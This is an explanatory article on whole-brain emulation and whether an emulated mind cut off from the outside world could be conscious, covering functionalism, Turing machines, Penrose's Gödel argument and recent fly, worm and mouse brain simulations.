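# Whole-brain emulation and whether a mind run inside a computer could be conscious with no connection to the outside world

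## What is a whole-brain emulation, and what does it mean to cut one off?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer process that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain, part by part, so that it thinks and behaves as that brain would. People often call the idea "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the working models so far are of small animals such as worms and flies. The idea interests philosophers because it gives a definite form to the old question of whether a machine that did everything a person's brain does would also have that person's kind of experiences. A narrower question is whether an emulation could still have experiences if nothing passed between the computer and the outside world for the whole run.

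### From a brain to a program

The standard plan for whole-brain emulation is to scan a brain, turn the scan into a model, and run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom worked it out in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and engineers.

The scan would most likely destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice under an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's participants thought the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In the second step, software traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another), sorts the cells into types and estimates how each part responds to signals. The result is a database of parts and connections. *State of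 Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a step before the scan, in which researchers record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, because a wiring map alone doesn't show how the cells behave.

A computer runs the model by storing the current state of every part, applying local rules to calculate the state a moment later, and repeating the process. How small the parts must be is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most workshop participants favoured the middle of the list, where the model tracks the firing of individual neurons and perhaps also the currents through their membranes and the chemistry inside them.

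The builders would need only a list of the brain's parts and the local rules those parts follow, not an understanding of how the brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that someone could know all the parts and rules and still have no insight into how they produce consciousness. Building an emulation would therefore not be enough for its makers to know whether it had experiences.

### Emulation and imitation

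A program can also copy a person's behaviour without copying the brain behind it. Sandberg and Bostrom state the difference formally. Take a system with an internal state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I and produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X and rules F and G. It imitates the first (Sandberg and Bostrom call this "simulation") if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f when the states of the two systems are paired one to one, in which case the outputs agree because the inner workings do.

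Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it could not, because it would contain whatever trace the event had left in the brain. A diary holds far too little information to determine its author's brain state. By the definition above, a model of a person built from writings and personality tests would be an imitation, although the LessWrong wiki article *Whole Brain Emulation* lists this method among the routes to emulation.

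The strict definition is too demanding in one respect. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay below the level of the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard does something the original might well have done on a given day, though not necessarily exactly what the original would have done.

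### Consciousness and functionalism

Here, a system is conscious, or aware, if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the examples of what it is like to see, hear, feel and think. No instrument measures experiences directly, and Chalmers argues that even complete knowledge of a system's structure and behaviour might settle whether it is alive and whether it is intelligent without settling whether it has experiences.

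Functionalism is the view that the causal roles of a system's states determine its mental states, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the usual example, pain. On this view, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish for the state to end, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may fill this role. If a state of a silicon machine filled it, the machine would be in pain too.

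Functionalists define mental states by their relations to one another as well as to behaviour, because an actor can wince without pain and a stoic can keep still in agony. Emulation therefore interests them more than imitation does. An emulation preserves the inner causal roles by construction, while a program that merely produces the right words may lack them.

Biological theorists, as Chalmers calls them, disagree with functionalists and hold that only living matter can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how neurons give rise to experience either, so being unable to explain how silicon could do it is no more a reason to rule out silicon than to rule out brains. This argument removes one reason to doubt that silicon could be conscious, but it gives no positive reason to believe that it could.

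### Two model machines

Arguments about emulation often use two abstract machines. Alan Turing described the first in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The head is always in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table of rules specifies, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In the first state, the head writes 0, moves right and enters the second. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first. Started on a blank tape, the machine writes 0101 and continues the pattern endlessly.

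In what Turing called an "automatic" machine, the state and the symbol under the head completely determine each step. He distinguished these from "choice" machines, which stop at certain points until an outside operator decides how they continue. An automatic machine needs no operator once it has started, and any data it requires can be on the tape from the beginning.

The second machine, the finite-state automaton, is simpler still. It has no tape, only a list of states and rules for which state follows which, for each input. A traffic light at a pedestrian crossing can serve as an automaton with three states. At each tick of its clock, somebody either has pressed the button or has not:

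| State now | Next state, button not pressed | Next state, button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | Amber |
| Amber | Red | Red |
| Red | Green | Green |

A traffic light on a timer, at a crossing with no button, is an automaton without input. Its table needs only one column, which takes it from green to amber, amber to red, and red back to green. The light in the table still has an input on a night when nobody comes to cross. It stays green until morning, but the right-hand column still applies, because a press at any moment would have turned it amber. Much in the debate about isolated minds depends on whether a system has no input at all or has one that isn't being used.

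### Four ways to isolate an emulation

Suppose Hanna is a bus driver, and a computer in a locked room emulates her brain for one day, from when she wakes at six until she falls asleep at eleven. At first, a cable through the wall connects the computer to a robot body with cameras for eyes, so the emulated Hanna sees the real street and can talk to people there. Then somebody unplugs the cable. What input the emulation still gets, if any, depends on how the engineers set up the run.

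| Version of the day | Input to the computer | Input to the simulated brain | Lasting physical trace outside | Outsiders could read its states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sealed | None | Yes, from a simulated world | Yes | Yes |
| Input-deprived | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Physically closed | None | Yes, in this example | None | No |
| Encrypted | None | Yes, in this example | Yes | Only with the key |

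In a sealed emulation, a simulated body and town replace the robot and the street, so the day goes on much as before. Sandberg and Bostrom describe this set-up as three linked programs. The brain model sends the signals that would move Hanna's arm. A body model turns them into arm movement, and an environment model calculates how the steering wheel and bus respond. The resulting sights, sounds and pressures return through the body model to the brain model. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent similarly assumes that emulations run in a self-contained, unobserved computer, with a simulated world rich enough to seem full of other people.

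Whether a sealed emulation has input depends on where one draws the boundary. The computer as a whole receives none, because the town, the passengers and the weather were all in memory when the run began, just as data can be on a Turing machine's tape from the start. The brain model receives plenty from the simulated world, as much as a living brain receives if that world is detailed enough. Anyone who argues that a mind needs input has to specify which boundary they mean. If they mean the brain's, a sealed emulation already meets the requirement.

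An input-deprived emulation loses both the town and the body. Hanna's brain model starts at six in the same state as before, but it receives no signals along the optic nerve, the auditory nerve or the spinal cord, and its commands to the muscles have no effect. If there is any experience in these seventeen hours, it has to come from memory, imagination or dreams. The engineers would still have to supply values for the glucose and hormone levels that a body normally regulates, but they could hold these steady, which would keep the chemistry going without conveying any information. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a body and a world are necessary only so far as the brain needs them to keep functioning in the short term. They add that people deprived of sensation or movement appear to develop deficits in thinking and perception within a few days, so one day is a fairly mild test.

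The nearest biological parallel is living brain tissue with no sensory connection to the outside. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini have asked whether such tissue could support consciousness, and they call the possible cases "islands of awareness" (Farrow, 2020, *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness*).

So far "isolated" has meant only that no signals pass in or out. The computer in the locked room still draws current and warms the air, a physical effect of Hanna's day that nobody could reverse. A physically closed emulation leaves no irreversible trace outside itself. An ordinary computer can't do this; the machine would have to work by reversible steps behind near-perfect shielding. Hanna can still have her whole town, and every step of the computation can be the same as in the sealed emulation. The reason to separate the two comes from the computer scientist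 Scott Aaronson, who discussed such cases in a talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's notes for an interview, Aaronson speculates that a conscious process has to "fully participate in the arrow of time". Aaronson warned at the start of the talk that it was for entertainment only, so it is best read as a source of hard cases and not as a settled theory.

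An encrypted emulation gives off heat like any other, and outsiders can inspect its memory, but they can't interpret it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry was the first to achieve, lets a computer carry out any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The engineers encrypt Hanna's brain, her body and the town before six o'clock, and the computer then simulates the day on the encrypted data. To anyone without the key, the computer appears to be turning one random-looking string into another. This seems less strange when the key is at hand. The post *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* compares the encryption to a virtual machine, one more layer of software between a program and the hardware. The case is harder when the key is far away or no longer exists.

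These conditions can be combined. An encrypted or physically closed run may contain a simulated world or give the brain no sensory input. The encrypted and physically closed examples here both include Hanna's town, so that only one thing changes at a time.

### What isolation puts in question

Hanna's day raises two separate questions. The first is whether an emulation can be conscious at all, even with the cable in place. A biological theorist will say no, and then pulling out the cable makes no difference, since there was no experience to lose. The second is whether isolation would take the experience away, which matters only to those who answer yes to the first question or think it likely.

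Functionalists must answer this second question because their definitions of mental states refer to the senses and behaviour. When Hanna catches her finger in the door of the simulated bus, the injury causes a state that makes her wince and pull back, so that state plays the causal role of pain. In the input-deprived run nothing ever injures her, and the most one can claim is that her brain model would enter that state if the right signals came. In an earlier paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers similarly argues that the brains of people who are blind, deaf and paralysed would still respond to stimulation of, for instance, the optic nerve, and that this capacity shows that a mind is there. On this view, such people are like the traffic light on a quiet night, and so is an input-deprived emulation if its program keeps the rules for signals that never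 come.

Worries about physical traces and decoding have nothing to do with the senses. Someone could consistently believe that Hanna is conscious in the sealed run but not in the physically closed one, even though both runs carry out the same computation, with the same town in it.

Whether the emulation would be conscious is a separate question from whether it would be Hanna herself or a new person with her memories. Chalmers illustrates the difference with a perfect twin, who would have the same kind of experiences as the original but be a different person.

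## Can a Turing machine run a person's brain?

A Turing machine works in separate steps with a finite set of symbols, while a brain is noisy and changes continuously. The question is whether the machine could run a brain in principle, so its speed and size don't matter. It has as much tape as it needs and may take a thousand years to simulate one second of Hanna's morning.

### Two theses with similar names

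People often answer this question by citing the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in 1936. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight, to get the result in a finite number of steps. Long multiplication is one such method. Hardly anyone doubts the thesis. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that logicians have defined effective methods in many different ways and every definition has picked out the same class of functions.

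The Church-Turing thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate, not about what a brain can do. The philosopher John Searle inferred from it in 1992 that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the arguments that Church and Turing gave do not support claims about simulating physical systems.

A different and much stronger claim is that a universal Turing machine (one that can run any other Turing machine's rules from its own tape) can simulate every finite physical system, including a brain, to any specified accuracy. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed an early version of this claim in 1985. Nobody knows whether it is true. In 1981 the mathematicians Pour-El and Richards found a possible counterexample in the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions. A wave that starts from computable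 conditions can develop in a way that no Turing machine can approximate, but it is not known whether such starting conditions can occur in nature.

Emulation needs only a small part of this physical thesis. The thesis could fail for some exotic wave without affecting Hanna's emulation. Her emulation requires only that her brain, at whatever level of detail her thinking depends on, follows rules that a computer can approximate to within the brain's own noise. A clerk could work through such rules on paper, so by the original Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine could too. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* leaves open whether a completed neuroscience will need functions that no effective method can calculate.

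### One neuron on the tape

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models in neuroscience. It is cruder than the models most emulation plans call for, but it shows how a continuous process becomes a list of steps. The cell's membrane collects electric charge, and the charge slowly leaks away. Let V be the voltage across the membrane, V_rest the voltage it settles at when nothing disturbs it, I the current coming in from other cells, R the membrane's resistance, and τ a time constant that sets how slowly the charge leaks. Then:

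τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, and the second raises it. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops to a reset value.

A Turing machine can't follow a continuous change, so the modeller chooses a short time step Δt and treats the rate of change as constant within it:

V(next) = V + (Δt/τ) × [−(V − V_rest) + R·I]

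Suppose the resting and reset voltages are both −70 millivolts, the threshold is −55, τ is 10 milliseconds, and a steady current makes R·I equal to 30 millivolts. With steps of 2 milliseconds, Δt/τ is 0.2.

| Time after the step (ms) | V before (mV) | Value in brackets | Change (× 0.2) | V after (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −70.00 | 0 + 30 = 30 | +6.00 | −64.00 |
| 4 | −64.00 | −6 + 30 = 24 | +4.80 | −59.20 |
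| 6 | −59.20 | −10.8 + 30 = 19.2 | +3.84 | −55.36 |
| 8 | −55.36 | −14.64 + 30 = 15.36 | +3.07 | −52.29: fires, resets to −70 |

The model neuron fires at 8 milliseconds. The equation's exact solution is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.93 milliseconds, so the coarse steps make it fire more than a millisecond late. Steps of 1 millisecond give 7 milliseconds, steps of 0.1 give 6.9, and steps of 0.01 give 6.93.

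A network works the same way. When a neuron fires, the rule adds current to each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the strength of the synapse between them. The tape lists every voltage and synapse strength, and the head updates them one by one, using the old values until all the new ones are ready. The order of the updates therefore doesn't affect the result, even though living neurons all change at once. If every number has a fixed number of digits, the network has a finite (though enormous) number of possible states, which makes it a finite-state automaton.

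### Exact futures and typical futures

Several objections start from features of real brains that this procedure leaves out. Their strength depends on whether the emulation is meant to be an exact copy or a typical one. An exact copy would do precisely what Hanna's own brain would have done that day, while a typical copy would meet only Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard of having the right odds for each thing she might do. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) similarly distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating some brain-like entity that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation.

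An emulation's failure to predict exactly what a brain will do is not in itself a sign that the emulation lacks a mind. If Hanna's real morning happened again with the molecules in her brain moving slightly differently, she might hum a different tune while driving, but she would be conscious both times.

**Continuous quantities.** A membrane's voltage can take any value within a range, and almost all of those values have endless strings of digits that no Turing machine could generate, because there are far more real numbers than Turing machines. Deutsch correctly concluded that a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a continuous system, but this rules out only a perfect copy. Infinite precision would matter more if brains could exploit it. In theory, neural networks whose connection strengths are exact real numbers can compute functions that no Turing machine can. But they would need unlimited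 precision, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, nobody could operate them reliably. Synapses are unlikely to have such precision, since molecules constantly knock against them and alter all but the first few digits of their strength.

**Chaos.** Suppose that chaos in Hanna's brain doubles small differences every tenth of a second. Over her seventeen-hour day they would double 612,000 times, and the engineers would need about 184,000 extra digits for every quantity to keep the copy exact until bedtime. A Turing machine has enough tape for that, but nobody can measure a synapse that precisely. The engineers therefore cannot forecast Hanna's actual day, but they can still run a day that begins from a state no instrument could tell apart from hers. The true rate of growth is unknown. Aaronson asks whether a microscopic change would take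 seconds, hours or days to alter the brain's activity, and thinks researchers could find out by experiment.

**Random noise.** Standard models treat the opening and closing of a neuron's sodium channels, which control its firing, as random. If this randomness is genuine, even a perfect scan wouldn't reveal which future Hanna's brain would have had. An ordinary Turing machine has no source of randomness, and an endless random sequence would almost certainly be one that no Turing machine could produce. But emulating one day of Hanna's life takes only a finite number of random digits, which the engineers can generate beforehand, from a radioactive sample for example, and write on the tape. The emulation then lives through one of the days Hanna might have had, with the same probability that she would have had it. Turing observed in 1950 that a machine with a random element can do more than a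 Turing machine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "doing more is not the same as computing more", because nobody can use a random process to solve a problem of their choosing.

**Quantum effects.** Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than any known method on ordinary computers, but they can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't. If neurons used quantum computation, emulating them might be impractically slow, but it would still be possible in principle. Copying is a more serious problem. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no physical procedure can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. If Hanna's next decision depended on the quantum state of a few molecules, no scan could capture that state while leaving the original intact.

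Such a dependence is conceivable. Aaronson imagines a single photon disturbing a few molecules near a sodium channel, which opens the channel and makes the neuron fire, and then others. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Aaronson quotes, said that nobody knew how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum fluctuations and how much from ordinary heat. In either case, the emulation would fail only to match exactly what the brain does in the future, unless minds depend on details that nobody can copy. Aaronson takes that possibility seriously but doesn't endorse it.

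### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that conscious understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no Turing machine can properly simulate. If he is right, a Turing machine could not run even a typical copy. His main argument comes from mathematical logic.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system F that includes enough arithmetic is incomplete. He constructed a sentence, G(F), that in effect means "F contains no proof of this sentence". A proof of G(F) in F would make the sentence false. So if F proves only truths, it contains no such proof, and G(F) is true.

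In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) concluded that the mind is not a machine. He reasoned that any machine that produces theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so there is a true sentence, called its Gödel sentence, that the machine can't produce but a human can see is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out the main replies. Hilary Putnam objected that a formal system's Gödel sentence is sure to be true only if the system is consistent, and that if people are formal systems, they can't prove their own consistency. Paul Benacerraf added that the formal system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence.

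Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a version designed to avoid these gaps, which Penrose (1996) restated in a reply to critics. Suppose some formal system F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians. "I am F" is shorthand for this supposition. A mathematician could then reason as follows:

1. If I am F, then F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, because my methods of proof are sound.
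2. F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F", must then be sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly the kind of thing F′ should be able to do.
5. The assumption has led to a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument much better than the earlier ones but blamed the contradiction on a different premise, the mathematician's certainty of being sound. For any reasoner that can do basic arithmetic and reason about its own beliefs, a standard construction gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "the reasoner doesn't believe G". The reasoner can work out that believing G would commit it to a contradiction. If it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes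 that it doesn't believe G. But that conclusion is equivalent to G, so it now believes G and has contradicted itself. The derivation works whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but can't be certain of it.

Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the reasoner asserts only sentences of the form "this Turing machine never halts." Chalmers's sentence G does not have that form. Penrose illustrates his reply with an imaginary reasoner that asserts such a sentence exactly when it is true, and that can trust itself without contradiction. This avoids the paradox, but the imaginary reasoner, unlike human mathematicians, is right by definition. In his 2016 talk *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson describes judging the consistency of axioms by trial and error, with confidence about familiar systems and none about exotic ones. Gödel's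 theorem doesn't prevent a program from guessing in the same fallible way.

The argument is even weaker when applied to an emulation. Hanna's emulation would update voltages rather than derive theorems from axioms. If she said that the axioms of arithmetic were consistent, her remark would result from simulated neurons firing, and it would be as fallible as the same remark from the biological Hanna. Chalmers points out that a simulation of a whole brain need not resemble a neat logical system. Logicians can convert it into one in principle, but the resulting rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were sound.

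Penrose also needs a physical process that computers can't simulate, and proposes one involving gravity and quantum mechanics in microtubules, thin protein tubes inside cells. If Penrose is right, an emulation couldn't reproduce even a typical day of Hanna's. Aaronson admires Penrose as almost the only sceptic about AI to name a physical property that would set brains apart from all existing computers. But Aaronson sees no compelling reason to think that any physical process can solve uncomputable problems. It is also unclear how such a process would help to explain experience. To Aaronson, a device that could always tell whether a Turing machine would halt seems just as robotic as a Turing machine. Chalmers sees no more reason why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness than why computation should. Without the argument from Gödel, the case for uncomputable physics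 in the brain has to rest on experiments.

### Interactive computation

As Hanna drives, her brain keeps receiving input that depends on what she has just done, because how she turns the wheel changes what she sees next. The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argued that interactive systems of this kind can do more than Turing machines. On their account, a Turing machine turns an input that is complete at the start into an output at the end, whereas an operating system, or a person driving, keeps receiving new input along the way. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2000) quote Wegner's view that Church's thesis is valid only "in the narrow sense". Wegner and Goldin also cited Turing's choice machines, which wait for an outside operator, as evidence that Turing didn't regard automatic machines as a complete model of computation.

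Turing's 1936 paper doesn't support this, since it shows that an automatic machine can do a choice machine's work by going through the possible choices in turn. More generally, an interactive program repeatedly calculates its next state and output from its present state and latest input, and a Turing machine can do each of those calculations. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, agrees that Turing machines can simulate interactive algorithms in terms of the relation between input and output. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, parodied Wegner and Goldin by adding a toaster to a Turing machine, which lets it make toast but not compute anything new.

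A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* accepts that no machine can compute functions that a Turing machine can't, and argues only that the standard Turing machine's way of operating is too narrow to cover everything computing machines do. This is a fair description of the connected emulation. While the cable runs to the real street, Hanna's next input is not on the tape, and nothing inside the computer determines it. If events in the street followed an uncomputable pattern, her responses might too.

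The sealed emulation doesn't have this complication. A Turing machine can exactly simulate any organ whose workings are computable, provided that the organ's input is also computable, as the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes. In the sealed run, the brain model's input comes from the simulated town, which is itself a computation. Let b be the state of the brain model and w the state of the simulated body and town:

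b(t+1) = F(b(t), w(t)),  w(t+1) = E(w(t), b(t))

These two rules cover every interaction between Hanna and the road. If s stands for both states together, the rules combine into one, s(t+1) = H(s(t)), which depends only on the previous state. If the tape at six o'clock holds the brain, the town and the random digits for the noise, the computer runs until eleven as one of Turing's automatic machines. The interaction Wegner and Goldin had in mind still takes place, but between two parts of the same machine. The input-deprived run also fits the model, with a fixed blank signal in place of w. In both runs the whole machine is an automaton without input, and some philosophers doubt that running one could be enough for a mind.

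## How far has brain emulation got, and does it work without a body?

Hanna's emulation may be possible in principle, but nobody is close to building it, and the main obstacle is data. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three capabilities: recording the activity of living brains, mapping their wiring, and running the resulting model, preferably with a body attached. They rated published brain models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. The gaps between species are very large:

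| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded one by one | Wiring mapped to the synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half of them at once | About ten animals |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 with the nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Whole nervous system, both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | A few tiny regions, in patients | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain |

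Even the recordings are less complete than the table suggests. Most use dyes or proteins that glow when calcium enters a cell, and typically capture one to thirty images a second, too slow to catch every spike (the brief pulse a neuron sends when it fires). One of the best worm datasets consists of 16-minute sessions.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least 2 zettabytes (two billion terabytes). But technicians can image dead tissue for as long as they like, whereas heat, scattered light and the space electrodes take up limit what they can record from a living brain. An emulation of Hanna would therefore depend on working out how her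 neurons behave largely from how they look.

### The virtual fly

The fruit fly is the largest animal for which researchers have tried brain emulation with a complete map. They sliced and imaged a fly's brain and used software to trace its neurons, much as Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed for a human brain. People then spent 33 person-years correcting the software's mistakes, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The resulting map, called a connectome, is in effect a huge table in which the entry A_ij gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit neuron i.

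In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this table into a working model in about the simplest way possible. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. The strength of each connection is

w_ij = k × A_ij

where k is a single number for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. Twenty synapses thus have four times the effect of five, whichever cells they join. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the model and produced the fly's feeding response, and stimulating the antennae similarly led to grooming. Nobody had trained the model to do either, so this is good evidence that the wiring alone contains some of a fly's behaviour.

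In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, attached this brain model to a simulated body. The company's video showed the fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself and then eating. The Decoder reported the announcement in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's chief executive wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", but *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* disputes this claim.

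Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes something more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and the body has 87 joints. They exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. When the body touches sugar or virtual dust, the program switches on the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain towards the body, and turns their activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "go faster".
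4. Separate controllers turn the instructions into joint movements, a physics program moves the body for 15 milliseconds, and the fly's new position determines what it senses next.

The wiring links sensation to action, so that sugar leads to feeding and dust to grooming. The walking comes from controllers that engineers had trained to imitate the gait of real flies, and the brain model sets only its speed and direction. Eon's team used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that a fly has, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. A model of the fly's visual system feeds activity into the brain model, but Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

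The virtual fly can't learn either, because the strengths of its connections never change. It also lacks hunger, hormones and most other internal states, so it can't react differently to sugar after eating, as a living fly does.

Critics focused on the walking. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to this body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's team made a similar point by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. They used deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to fit the worm's motor signals to the fly's leg muscles, and the hybrid walked. Walking is therefore no evidence that a brain model is accurate. Shiu partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of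 a fly".

The worm experiment doesn't affect the 2024 result on feeding and grooming, which involved no body and no training on those behaviours. There is also some evidence that fly wiring suits a fly's body. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly connectome as a trainable controller for a simulated fly, and it needed less training to learn to move than other kinds of network did. The behaviour still came from the training, so they built a controller with a fly's wiring rather than an emulation of a fly.

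### Adding the nerve cord

Eon needed hand-made links partly because its brain model stops at the neck. A fly's ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, lies between the brain and the legs. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly that includes the cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

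Within days, people were posting videos of the male fly's brain playing video games and controlling a robot. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demos did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw. Other programs put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and that network could have performed the task with almost any wiring underneath. Mineault concludes that a full loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

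### What wiring leaves out

Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm's nervous system since 1986, pieced together from several animals, but they still can't emulate the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produces basic crawling, but signals in its model pass from the nervous system to the body and not back. A newer model, BAAIWorm, includes simple sensing and reproduces the worm's zigzag path. Progress has been slow partly because neurons also influence each other chemically, outside their synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated worm neurons one at a time with light and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict.

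Synapses that look alike can also behave differently, depending on the proteins in them and the cell they belong to. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, therefore propose training a program to estimate how each part of a tissue would behave from detailed images that include its molecules. To train it, researchers would have to measure how living tissue responds to stimulation and drugs, then image the same tissue, for many samples. No such dataset exists at the required scale. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, co-wrote the paper, so he and the company's critics largely agree on this point.

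The missing details probably matter more for a person than for a fly. Fly brains are wired much alike, and Mineault notes that their wiring drives function, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function depends on learning. A single constant k may be enough to make a generic fly extend its mouthparts towards sugar, but Hanna's knowledge of her bus route is presumably stored in differences between synapses that such a constant would erase.

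### Mouse and human brains on supercomputers

The largest simulations have a different weakness, as they do not copy any individual brain. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model had nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Each neuron was divided into hundreds of compartments with their own voltages, making the model far more detailed than the fly's. According to GeekWire, simulating one second of the mouse's brain activity took up to 32 seconds. The model could not change its connections, and it lacked neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond) and detailed sensory input. Anton Arkhipov, a member of the team, stressed that running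 such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a human-sized network of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The program used brain scans to set how many neurons each small region received and how likely regions were to be connected. Scans of this kind can't show individual synapses, so the program drew those at random and kept them fixed. To save memory, it can redraw the same synapses from a random seed whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. An emulation of Hanna couldn't use this method, because her particular synapses would have to come from her brain and no short seed would reproduce them.

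Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computing a human brain would need in real time. Later work on mice gives a rough check on their figures, if one multiplies the cost per mouse neuron by 86 billion:

| Level of detail | 2008 estimate (operations per second) | Scaled up from mouse models |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons with one or a few compartments | 10^18 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
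| Detailed electrical model of each neuron | 10^22 | About 2 × 10^21 |

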